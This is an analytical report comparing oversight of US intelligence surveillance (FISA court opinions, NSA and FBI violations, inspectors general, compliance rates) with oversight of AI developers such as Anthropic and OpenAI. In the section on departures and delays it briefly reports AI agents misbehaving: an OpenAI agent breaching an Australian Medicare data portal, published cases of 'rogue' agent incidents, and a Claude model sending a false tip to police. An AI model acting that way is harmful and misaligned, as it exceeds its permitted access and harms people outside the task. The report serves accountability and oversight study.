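The most useful evidence came from NSA staff examining a sample of 50,440 of the roughly 13.25 million transactions collected in six months. In the sample, 5,081 transactions contained several messages, and ten of those included at least one message between people who were all inside the United States. From this the NSA estimated that it collected between 2,000 and 10,000 multi-message transactions a year that included such a domestic message.

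Bates then asked about transactions that contained only one message. The NSA gave him no estimate, but said that purely domestic messages should be no more common among these than among the bundled ones. Bates therefore applied the rate for bundled transactions, 10 in 5,081 or about 0.197 percent, to the roughly 11.9 million single-message transactions in the six months. The result was about 23,000, so the NSA might be collecting up to 46,000 more purely domestic messages a year. Bates could calculate this only because the government had given him the sample, which he could not check.

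The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011, written by Bates, approved most of what the government wanted but found that the government's rules for handling many of the bundled transactions violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment. Bates gave the government 30 days to fix the rules or stop collecting those transactions. On 30 November, the court approved stricter rules from the government that, among other things, prohibited analysts from searching upstream data for Americans.

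Bates added in a footnote that he was "troubled" by the disclosure because it was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted to a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme. One of the earlier two was the phone-records case. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Bates clearly felt "caught off guard".

The government had called the collection of domestic messages a "failure" of its technical safeguards, but Bates found no sign of a malfunction. The equipment had worked as designed, and the government had described it incorrectly to the court.

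### Prohibited searches

The third case involved violations of the ban that had resolved the second. NSA analysts kept searching upstream data for Americans after November 2011, and the court knew about some of these searches but not how common they were.

The NSA's inspector general found the problem by examining searches from the first three months of 2015. The agency's compliance office reviewed other periods, and the early results suggested the problem was widespread in all of them. On 4 October 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer held a hearing on that year's renewal of Section 702, but the government did not mention these reviews. It told the court about them orally on 24 October and in writing on 26 October, the day Collyer was due to rule.

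At a second hearing that day, Collyer blamed the earlier silence on an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA. According to the blog emptywheel, the total delay in telling the court about the searches was ten months.

In its first full explanation, in January 2017, the government blamed mainly human error. It also mentioned that some NSA systems searched upstream data unless the analyst opted out, the same design that led FBI staff to search Section 702 data by accident. But the reviews had not covered systems unconnected to the NSA's tool for auditing searches, and in March the agency was still trying to list every system that held upstream data. The government wanted until 26 May to resolve this, but Collyer gave it until 28 April.

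On 30 March the government told the court that the NSA would stop collecting messages that were merely about a target and would destroy the upstream data it already had. Collyer approved the revised programme on 26 April. She also lifted the ban that analysts had been breaking and let them search the new, narrower collection for Americans, because it would no longer include the messages that had worried the court most. The analysts now had far less data to search.

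Collyer, writing for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, complained that the government failed "too often" to notify the court promptly. One notice took eleven months, which the government blamed partly on the time the NSA had spent developing a remedy. Collyer replied that a preliminary notice is meant to inform the court while the agency is still investigating. In another case, the government attributed a five-month delay to a reorganization of NSA offices.

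The FBI had trouble recognizing what it had to report. In 2015 the court ordered the government to report every time FBI staff searched for evidence of an ordinary crime and read Section 702 information about an American as a result. The FBI reported one set of such searches, in a child abuse case, and only after NSD asked whether there were any. The court wanted to learn how often such searches happened, but the low count was poor evidence that they were rare, because the FBI had overlooked the only ones it reported.

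### Misunderstanding and concealment

None of the three judges found that a particular official had lied. To conceal a violation, a person must know both what the system does and what the agency has told the overseer. In the phone-records case, the people who knew each of these things mostly worked in different offices. The engineers and analysts knew which numbers were on the alert list, and the lawyers knew what the reports to the court said. The upstream case may have been similar. Someone at the NSA must have known how the collection equipment worked but may never have read the filings.

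The 2016 case is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. By the time of the first hearing, the NSA had written findings about searches that the court's rules prohibited. The hearing was about whether to renew those rules, so anyone preparing for it would almost certainly have seen that the findings were relevant. Collyer described the failure to tell the court as institutional, which leaves open whether any one person decided to withhold the findings or each office assumed that another would report them.

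An overseer should expect even innocent errors to favour the institution making them. The NSA's interpretation of "archived" allowed it to do more than the court intended, and in both the phone-records and upstream cases the government made its programme sound narrower than it was. Random errors would sometimes have made a programme sound broader. This pattern doesn't prove bad faith, because an agency has little reason to question an interpretation that lets it carry on working, while an overly strict one soon produces complaints from analysts.

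Misunderstandings are in some ways harder to deal with than lies, because people who share a false belief don't know there is anything to confess or report. Penalties for dishonesty would not have corrected the August 2006 report, whose author was trying to get it right. Having people compare the system with its description did work. The NSA's director ordered a full technical review on 15 January 2009, and within five weeks it had found the second automated tool, which the agency had overlooked for almost three years.

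Defenders of the agencies reply that the agencies reported all of these violations themselves. NSA (2017), which announced the end of "about" collection, stated that when incidents occur, "we immediately report them to oversight bodies". The government's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications* calls the prohibited searches inadvertent. The reply has some force, because in each case the court first learned of the problem from the government, and an agency set on hiding its violations would not have employed inspectors to count them. Collyer criticized individual delays but concluded that oversight inside the agencies and at the Justice Department generally found and fixed problems promptly.

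The notice that came eleven months late is hard to call "immediate." People other than the staff running the searches discovered the problems. NSD's lawyers helped uncover the first, and the NSA's inspector general and compliance office documented the third. Self-reporting therefore worked to the extent that others checked the staff's work. Overseers also cannot tell from an agency's reports how many violations it missed.

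*NSA's Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer's "Lack of Candor" Accusations* (emptywheel, 2017) makes a different criticism, that the NSA had lost control of its upstream searches by 2015 at the latest, and that candour may be the wrong thing to worry about if an agency can keep running a system in that state. The record partly supports this. All three programmes kept collecting data while the court investigated, and only Walton cut off the analysts' access. But the judges' restraint may also help explain why the government came forward, since officials have a strong reason not to report a violation if they expect the court to close the programme as soon as they do.

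In January 2023 a British court, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had held surveillance data unlawfully for years and had not properly disclosed the problem to those who approved its warrants. In another case, the government asked the High Court in 2022 to stop the BBC from identifying an MI5 informant. An MI5 witness told the court that the service had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are, but an MI5 officer had told the BBC's reporter that the man was an informant, and the reporter had notes and a recording to prove it. MI5 apologized in 2025 and said after internal inquiries that it had not meant to mislead anyone. In July 2025 the High Court found those inquiries seriously deficient, recommended a new one under the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the intelligence services, and left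 open the possibility of contempt proceedings. The BBC could expose the false evidence because it was a party to the case and knew what had happened, whereas the FISA court rarely hears from anyone in that position.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An AI developer has no court to report to, and it makes most disclosures about its own failings to the public. The closest thing to an informed overseer is an outside evaluator whom the company allows to see internal evidence. METR has filled this role for Anthropic several times in 2026, with mixed verdicts.

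In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and found that it generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, however, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the danger from AI systems automating AI research was low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to show much. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also found that the February report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

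In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's threshold was a doubling of the rate of progress it had made before AI assistance. METR could compare this statement with the report's private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added Anthropic's central estimate, which was just below two and which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

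Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

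The public sentence was therefore a defensible best estimate, but it was misleading about how uncertain the company was. Leaving out Anthropic's private doubts was the kind of omission that Rule 13(a) covers when the missing fact is important enough to affect a judge's decision. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported only that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast, so its readers could not have known from the article how close the call was.

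METR's own figure is uncertain too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true rate were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times the historical one. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR's criticism of the August report is therefore strongest on wording, and METR has not shown that Anthropic's central estimate was wrong.

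METR staff reached these conclusions after working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, an effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR had more access to Anthropic than the FISA court has ever had to the NSA's systems, because it could examine internal data as well as Anthropic's description of it.

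Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a reasonable worry for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions also mean that few outsiders can check whether METR read the evidence correctly. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

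The agreement limited the damage by letting METR say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what they are missing, unlike readers of a risk report that leaves something out with no notice of the omission. The public could not read the 2009 and 2011 FISA court opinions until 2013, and even then the government had blacked out many passages.

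METR's main limitation is that it can't compel a company to act. Walton could stop the NSA's analysts from searching until the agency had earned back his trust. METR can only publish a disagreement, and only if the company lets it see enough to form one. METR's criticism may have prompted Anthropic to announce five days later that it had met its threshold, but the company was free to ignore the criticism. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how easily that can happen within a single document, arguing that the August report concedes versions of his objections at several points and then reaches the same conclusions anyway.

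### Departures and delays

Anthropic has sometimes reported breaches of its own policy without prompting. When it published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it listed several ways it had fallen short of the old one, including finishing one set of evaluations three days late and leaving basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities out of some tests. The company judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. No law required it to disclose them, and few readers would otherwise have noticed. But Anthropic itself decided what counted as a departure, how serious it was and when to announce it. For the FBI and NSA, NSD and the court are involved in those decisions.

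The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a more serious admission in the risk report, an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous requests. Because Anthropic had not noticed the gap, it had assessed chemical and biological risk on the assumption that a safeguard was more complete than it was. It revised its earlier assessment for the worse. This is closer to the alert list than to Collyer's case, because Anthropic could not report a gap it had not found.

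OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to tell affected outsiders about incidents in 2026. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) in the technology magazine *Information Age*. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", *Fortune* reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

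These dates combine the time it took to notice an incident with the time it took to report it. The distinction matters because better monitoring helps a company notice incidents sooner, but prompt reporting also requires a rule about when to report. The eleven-month delay described in Collyer's opinion clearly included late reporting, since the NSA spent part of that time working on a remedy. AI developers will also be tempted to wait until they can announce the cause and the fix together. This makes for a better announcement but leaves the people affected unable to protect themselves in the meantime. State laws now set deadlines for reporting some incidents, but a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't make companies discover incidents sooner.

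Developers also have less reason than the NSA to report their own violations. The NSA reported to judges who met in secret and usually let its programmes continue. When an AI developer publishes an admission, competitors, customers and lawyers can read it the same day. Developers will therefore probably report small problems they have already corrected fairly readily, and be slower to report those that could lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a product. They might disclose more in confidential reports to an overseer with real powers, but the public would then learn of the problems late, as it did with the alert list.

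The intelligence record also suggests that most false statements in developers' safety reports will come from people who believe them. The staff who write a risk report are rarely the engineers who configure the classifiers, and the systems change faster than the NSA's did. Developers can also repeat a mistake from one report to the next, as the NSA did for more than two years with its false description of the alert list.

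## Inspectors general and internal auditors

The NSA's inspector general uncovered the agency's prohibited searches by reviewing three months of search records. The staff running the searches had not reported them, and the court could not inspect the records itself. Inspectors general and internal auditors work inside an institution, where they can read records that outsiders never see. But they may depend on the people they investigate for their budgets, their jobs and access to records.

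### What gives an inspector general force

Congress created inspectors general across the federal government in 1978, mainly to catch fraud and waste. *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight* (Sinnar 2012) explains why they are stronger than most internal overseers. The president appoints those at the major departments and the Senate confirms them, so a department's head cannot fire them. The president can, but must give Congress the reasons in writing. Inspectors general report to Congress, which gives the department a reason to cooperate. They have their own staff and access to independent lawyers. If they think their budget is too small to do the job, the president must pass that complaint on to Congress. They can also read classified documents, including some the government could withhold from a court as state secrets.

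Inspectors general also choose what to investigate. Glenn Fine, the Justice Department's inspector general from 2000 to 2011, told Lawfare that inspectors general often ask agency leaders for suggestions but get few, because leaders find it hard to request an open audit of their own work.

However, the heads of national security agencies can block an investigation on security grounds if they tell Congress. Access to records has also been disputed. The 1978 act gave inspectors general a right to "all records" that an agency holds about its programmes, but in 2010 FBI lawyers began to argue that other laws protected some of them, such as grand jury and wiretap material. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel largely agreed in 2015, in an opinion that the Heritage Foundation's *The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General* calls faulty. Congress overrode the opinion in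 2016, but in the meantime the department's inspector general had sometimes needed permission from its leaders to read the files he was investigating.

### National security letters

The FBI can use a national security letter to demand a customer's records from a phone company, bank, internet provider or credit agency without a judge's approval. The Patriot Act of 2001 made these letters much easier to use. It let the head of any FBI field office sign them, and the records only had to be relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation, even if they didn't concern a suspected foreign agent. The FBI made 143,074 requests in such letters between 2003 and 2005.

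Congress told the inspector general to find out whether the FBI was misusing this power. Fine's staff interviewed more than 100 FBI employees and visited field offices in New York, Chicago, Philadelphia and San Francisco, where they read 77 case files and 293 letters. They published the results in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2007).

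The whole FBI had reported 26 possible violations to its headquarters lawyers in three years. Fine's staff found 22 unreported ones in those 77 files alone. The sample was not random, but the investigators had no reason to think these four offices were worse than the rest.

Ten of the 22 violations began with a company's mistake, such as sending phone records for a longer period than the letter covered. The FBI had either missed the extra records or not reported them. Other violations were the FBI's own. In one spying case, agents demanded full credit reports, which the law allowed only in terrorism cases. Seven letters that had passed three levels of review cited the wrong legal grounds or asked for records other than those supervisors had approved. Fine's staff found confusion about the law but no deliberate violations. The FBI did not issue full guidance on which mistakes to report until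 November 2006, five years after the Patriot Act.

The investigators also compared the case files with the database that the FBI used to count its letters for Congress. The files contained about 17 percent more letters than the database. The investigators estimated that about 8,850 requests were missing from the database, so Congress had received figures that were too low.

The FBI then checked its own random sample. *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2008) compares the results with those of his office.

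| Who looked | What they examined | Possible violations |
|---|---|---|
| FBI staff, reporting their own errors | All letters, 2003–2005 | 26 |
| The inspector general's staff | 77 case files with 293 letters, 2003–2005 | 22 more |
| FBI inspectors | A random 10 percent of case files, 2003–2006 | At least 640 |

If the rest of the files were similar, the FBI had committed as many as 6,400 possible violations in four years. FBI staff had reported fewer than 2 percent of the possible violations that the bureau's inspectors found. The inspectors found violations at a rate of 9.4 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for Fine's staff, so his small sample had not exaggerated the problem. When Fine's staff rechecked some of the same files, they found violations that the inspectors had missed.

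FBI staff reported 84 possible violations in 2006, more than three times as many as in the previous three years combined. This was before the inspector general published his first report on the letters and before the FBI began the reforms that followed. He thought much of the increase came from the attention his unfinished review was drawing to the subject, along with more training, guidance and oversight at the FBI. A review may therefore improve self-reporting even before it is finished.

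After the inspector general's 2007 report on national security letters, the FBI built a new system for tracking the letters, trained its staff and set up a compliance office. The Justice Department's National Security Division began its own reviews of the letters. A year later, the chief lawyer in each field office still reviewed letters for the boss who signed them, and some of these lawyers were reluctant to object for fear of antagonizing that boss.

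### Exigent letters

The 2007 review also uncovered more than 700 "exigent letters", in which FBI staff asked phone companies for immediate access to records, citing an emergency and saying a subpoena would follow. Fine's office investigated these letters separately and published its findings in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010).

One headquarters unit had issued at least 722 of the letters between March 2003 and November 2006, covering more than 2,000 phone numbers. Often there was no emergency, and in most cases nobody had requested a subpoena. Employees of three phone companies worked inside the unit's office, where they could search their companies' databases. A second *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010) quotes an official who compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room".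 The phone company employees sometimes wrote the letters themselves and gave them to FBI staff to sign. For at least 3,500 numbers, the FBI requested records without a letter, by email, by phone or on a sticky note.

Some staff said they had signed letters they knew to be false because they thought someone else had approved them, and others said they had inherited the practice. FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 but did not stop their use. After Fine's investigators started asking questions in 2006, FBI officials issued 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover records they already had, which the law did not allow. In one leak investigation, the FBI kept reporters' phone records in a database for more than three years, until the inspector general's staff found that the FBI had obtained them improperly.

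After the March 2007 report, the FBI banned exigent letters, moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices and deleted the records for nearly 20 percent of the phone numbers involved. No court had stopped the practice, because the people affected did not know about it and could not sue.

But the FBI also looked for a way around the finding. When it read a draft of the 2010 report, it argued for the first time that the law had let it obtain some of these records without any letter or emergency. The Office of Legal Counsel agreed that the law allowed this in certain circumstances. The FBI said it did not intend to use this power to its full extent. Fine urged Congress to examine the opinion, because obtaining records this way involved none of the safeguards that came with national security letters. Two years later, Sinnar noted that Congress had still not acted on Fine's request to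 control this power.

### When inspectors general protect rights

Sinnar's *Protecting Rights from Within* compares five investigations by inspectors general at the Justice Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security. They covered national security letters, the detention of hundreds of immigrants after September 2001, CIA interrogations, the transfer of a Canadian citizen to Syria, and military monitoring of protests. Sinnar found that the investigations varied widely in independence and rigour.

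The best inspectors general exposed conduct that no court had reviewed, and some criticized conduct that might have been lawful. In 2003, Fine's office condemned the harsh and prolonged detention of immigrants even though the Office of Legal Counsel had approved it and the courts had not yet ruled. He also faulted government lawyers for not questioning its legality more vigorously. This partly answers Schlanger's complaint that officials stop asking whether a policy is wise once a lawyer has approved it. Inspectors general can also recommend detailed changes to procedures, because they know how an agency works.

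Sinnar found that inspectors general had less effect on powerful people and broad policies. None of the five investigations led to consequences for senior officials or greatly limited what an agency could legally do. Inspectors general also avoided ruling on constitutional rights. They cannot enforce their recommendations, so they depend on agencies and Congress to act, and both have little political reason to protect unpopular groups such as immigrants suspected of terrorism.

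The CIA case shows that an inspector general can be valuable and that the job carries risks. In 2004 the agency's inspector general reported that interrogators had gone beyond even the permissive legal advice they had received, waterboarding one prisoner 183 times. The findings reportedly helped persuade the Office of Legal Counsel to withdraw its approval of harsh interrogation, though it later approved it again. In 2007 the CIA, then led by former NSA director Michael Hayden, investigated the inspector general's office. That office ended up with an ombudsman to hear complaints against it and a new official to check the quality of its work.

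Sinnar proposed modest reforms, such as publishing more reports and letting inspectors general compel former officials to testify. She did not want to let inspectors general enforce their recommendations, because they probably feel freer to criticize an agency when they do not have to impose the remedy.

### The 2025 review of FBI searches

The inspector general's October 2025 review of the FBI's Section 702 searches was less independent than the earlier reviews of national security letters. In 2007 the investigators read case files themselves, and in 2008 they rechecked files that FBI inspectors had already reviewed. In 2025 they relied on the judgement of the Justice Department's National Security Division about which searches broke the rules.

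The DOJ Office of the Inspector General had sensible reasons to rely on the National Security Division (NSD). NSD's lawyers are the department's experts on the subject and had discovered many of the FBI's violations, and Congress had given the inspector general 545 days to finish the review. But if NSD had misclassified a whole type of search, the review would repeat the mistake. This may have happened. If press accounts of the FISA court's March 2026 ruling are right, the department's lawyers had accepted a filter tool that the court considers a way of running queries.

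The inspector general's staff were also cautious about using their powers. When Deputy Director Dan Bongino declined an interview, they chose not to try to compel him to testify, mainly because he had held the post for only a few weeks of the period under review. The office had only an acting head when it published the review, because Horowitz had left that summer to become inspector general of the Federal Reserve. Sinnar had warned that acting inspectors general may lack the authority and the incentive to be tough, though the review contains no evidence that having an acting head affected its findings.

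### The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing

The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing is in a weaker position because it is part of the FBI. Attorney General William Barr authorized it in August 2020, after the Carter Page report and years of improper searches. He wanted an assistant director, one of the Bureau's senior officials, to lead it. Its duties included regularly auditing the FBI's wiretap applications, searches and handling of Americans' information.

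The office never had enough people for this. When the inspector general's staff examined it, its national security unit had three FBI employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacant posts. Its leaders had found candidates for some of the posts, but a government hiring freeze in January 2025 blocked the hires. The contractors' agreement was due to end in 2026, which would halve the unit's staff. It had no lawyers of its own, and it did not get records of searches in one of the FBI's two main systems until March 2025, more than four years after it opened.

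The inspector general's staff thought the FBI's internal auditors were competent and committed. The auditors had begun ten audits and finished five, and had built a tool that showed each field office's lawyers how their colleagues were searching. But officials at the Justice Department's National Security Division told the inspector general that the auditors did not know enough to decide on their own which violations to report to the FISA court.

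In March 2025, while the inspector general was evaluating the office on Congress's orders, the FBI told the office's staff that it would move them into the Inspection Division and eliminate the assistant director's post. The assistant director resigned in April, and an acting section chief took over. The Justice Department had still not approved the reorganization when the inspector general reported in October. The remaining auditors said their mission had not changed.

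Congress had been prepared to rely on this office. Under the 2024 act, NSD's duty to review every U.S. person query would end on 20 April 2026, or sooner if the attorney general certified that the FBI had its own process for auditing them. The inspector general recommended that NSD continue its reviews anyway. In April 2026 the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that every such query still received two audits after the search, and judged the FBI's auditing more thorough than before. The loss of its leader had therefore not visibly weakened the office's routine checks. It is harder to know whether an acting section chief would bring unwelcome findings to the FBI's leaders.

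### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general by email. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports that each two-sentence email gave "changing priorities" as the reason, and that only two cabinet departments, one of them the Justice Department, kept their inspectors general.

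The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal. Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department, who had previously been the NSA's inspector general. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, according to Spector.

The judge did not reinstate the eight inspectors general, so the notice requirement has not protected any of them in practice. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) explains that she did not consider the loss of 30 days in office serious enough to justify reinstatement. If she had reinstated them, Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. She postponed the rest of the case, including their claim for back pay, until the Supreme Court had ruled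 on the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* lists the case as ongoing, with court records updated to July 2026.

Opinions differ on how much damage the dismissals did. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* argues that Trump has largely, though not entirely, brought inspectors general under his control, and that Congress deserves much of the blame. The inspectors general's council has elected Cheryl Mason, Trump's choice for inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs, as its leader. The inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security kept his job but told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. According to Public Citizen, the department had revoked or denied the office's access to at least eight databases. Protecting inspectors general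 from dismissal is of little use if they cannot see the records. *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) calls for stronger legal protection of their independence.

In the same month, Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left one member, Beth Williams, and too few people for a formal vote. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's alert list in 2009, ruled two of the dismissals unlawful, but an appeals court suspended his order. Michigan Public's *Appeals court hands Trump a victory* (2025) reports that in December the same court upheld the dismissal of members of two other independent agencies because the agencies wielded significant executive power.

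The Board's staff kept working, and their April 2026 report on Section 702 is a detailed source. But it named only Williams, and no full Board voted on it. It also gives readers no guide to which conclusions are in dispute, unlike the Board's 2023 report on Section 702, on which members split three to two and published their disagreements.

### Board committees and trusts at AI developers

AI developers have no inspectors general. The bodies that come closest are attached to their boards of directors.

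When OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore overseeing his own decisions. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would belong to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and that it could halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allowed it.

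No inspector general has a power like that. But the committee hears about safety tests mainly from the executives who want to release the model. Some of the people around it understand this problem well. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA until 2024, became a member, and OpenAI named John Carlin, a former head of NSD, as an adviser. Still, Fine's office found the FBI's unreported violations by sending investigators to read case files, and part-time directors can hardly do similar work without a staff.

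The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, they choose their own successors and gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the company's directors. That power is a stronger sanction than a critical report. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trustees also learn of most decisions on risk reports only afterwards.

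| | Justice Department inspector general | FBI Office of Internal Auditing | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members or head? | The president, with the Senate's consent | The FBI director | The foundation's board | The existing trustees |
| Who pays for it? | Congress | The FBI | OpenAI | Anthropic, as far as is publicly known |
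| Who can abolish it? | Congress, though the president can dismiss its head | The FBI, with the department's approval | The foundation's board, despite its promises to two states | A large majority of shareholders |
| Can it publish? | Yes, except for classified passages | It reports inside government | Its proceedings are confidential | Its announced powers do not include publishing |

The two company bodies are better protected from the chief executive than the FBI's auditors are from the FBI director, but they are much worse than an inspector general at informing outsiders. Fine had no power to stop the exigent letters, yet they ended once he had described them in public. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that his committee could request delays to a release, but he would not say whether it had ever stopped or changed one. The public therefore can't tell whether the committee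 blocks dangerous releases or approves everything.

### Internal audit at AI developers

In the 2023 paper *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, GovAI researcher Jonas Schuett recommended that developers give their boards better information by setting up a permanent team to test whether safety procedures work. The team would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Employees could also take concerns to the team. Banks and many other large companies already have such teams.

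Schuett acknowledged that auditors cost money and slow people down, that their success depends on how willing they are to find problems, and that there was little empirical evidence of the benefits he hoped for. The FBI's experience provides some evidence. The 2007 investigation suggests that people who did not do the work can discover, by reading a modest number of files, that self-reporting has almost completely failed. The history of the Office of Internal Auditing suggests that a competent team can still end up with most of its posts empty if its budget and leadership depend on the institution it audits.

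Having the auditors report to the board would avoid part of that problem, because an executive could not then move them into another department. The board would also have to protect their budget and let them read raw test results, monitoring logs and internal messages without first asking the safety staff. Without that access, they could wait years for records, as the FBI's auditors did for those from one of the two search systems.

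AI developers now face outside pressure to set up internal auditing. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to make someone responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, and suggests a head of internal audit as one option. The accord that six companies signed in September 2026 also includes an internal team to test controls. A developer could satisfy either with a team that only checks whether forms are complete. The 2007 and 2008 figures suggest there will be many unreported violations, so a team that regularly finds them, especially in its first years, would be a better sign that the auditing works.

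### Safety teams

Much of the internal criticism at AI developers has come from safety research teams, which have no protected status. In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. *Fortune* later reported that the team never received it. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded a team that advised on readiness for advanced AI in October 2024 and another concerned with the company's mission in February 2026. The reported end of its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes, would be the fourth such closure in just over two years.

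These teams were not auditors, and fast-growing companies often reorganize. OpenAI has said it spread the work across other teams, which may bring safety staff closer to the engineers building its models. But staff who move into a product or research group answer to that group's managers, much as the FBI's field office lawyers answered to the people whose letters they reviewed.

Trump had to break a law to dismiss the inspectors general without notice, and a judge said so publicly. An AI developer can close a safety team without breaking any law or telling anyone, and the public usually finds out from journalists or departing staff. It can also weaken a team by leaving posts vacant or withholding computing power. Outsiders could detect this only if the developer published what it had promised the team and what the team received.

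## What a reported compliance rate measures

Agencies and their overseers often summarize many checks in one percentage. The FBI's *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), a one-page official sheet, gives a compliance rate of 98.9 percent for U.S. person queries. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General put the rate at 98.6 percent for the year after April 2024, or 99.3 percent when it counted only searches that failed the legal standard as noncompliant.

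A violation rate is the number of violations found divided by the number of actions counted. It depends on which actions the agency records, what reviewers treat as a violation, how many cases they examine and how they choose them. An agency can therefore honestly report 99 percent compliance while breaking its rules much more often than one time in a hundred.

### The NSA's 2,776 incidents

In 2013 *The Washington Post* published an internal audit that former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. In it, the NSA (2012) counted 2,776 incidents at its Washington-area offices in the year to March 2012. The newspaper reported that the total would have been substantially higher if the audit had covered the agency's other sites. About three quarters of the incidents involved surveillance under Executive Order 12333, which the FISA court does not supervise.

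The total mixes very different events. Of the 865 incidents in the last quarter, 586 involved "roamers", foreigners under lawful NSA surveillance abroad whose phones then became active in the United States. The agency seldom knows about such trips in advance, and the audit calls these incidents "largely unpreventable". The number of incidents rose by 11 percent that quarter, possibly because more Chinese targets had travelled to see their families for the Lunar New Year.

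Improper database searches are better evidence of how carefully staff worked. The NSA recorded 115 of them that quarter, 53 percent more than in the quarter before, and blamed human error or poor preparation for all but one. In 55 cases the analyst's search was too broad, and in 17 the analyst made a typing error. The total rose by only 11 percent, so it did not show the larger increase in improper searches.

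The number of reported incidents also depended on how agencies counted them. Reported incidents of mistaken collection from cables that carry foreign messages across the United States rose from 7 to 27 in one quarter because the NSA had changed its counting method. The NSA counted about 3,032 files of phone records kept beyond a five-year limit as one incident. At the FBI, by contrast, one improper decision about a batch of searches could add many violations to the count.

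### Twenty million searches a month

In the NSA's *Press Briefing* (2013), its director of compliance, John DeLong, responded by comparing about 100 improper searches with the 20 million searches the agency ran each month, which gave an error rate of 0.0005 percent. He had divided a quarter's violations by one month's searches, so his method should have given a lower rate of about 0.0002 percent.

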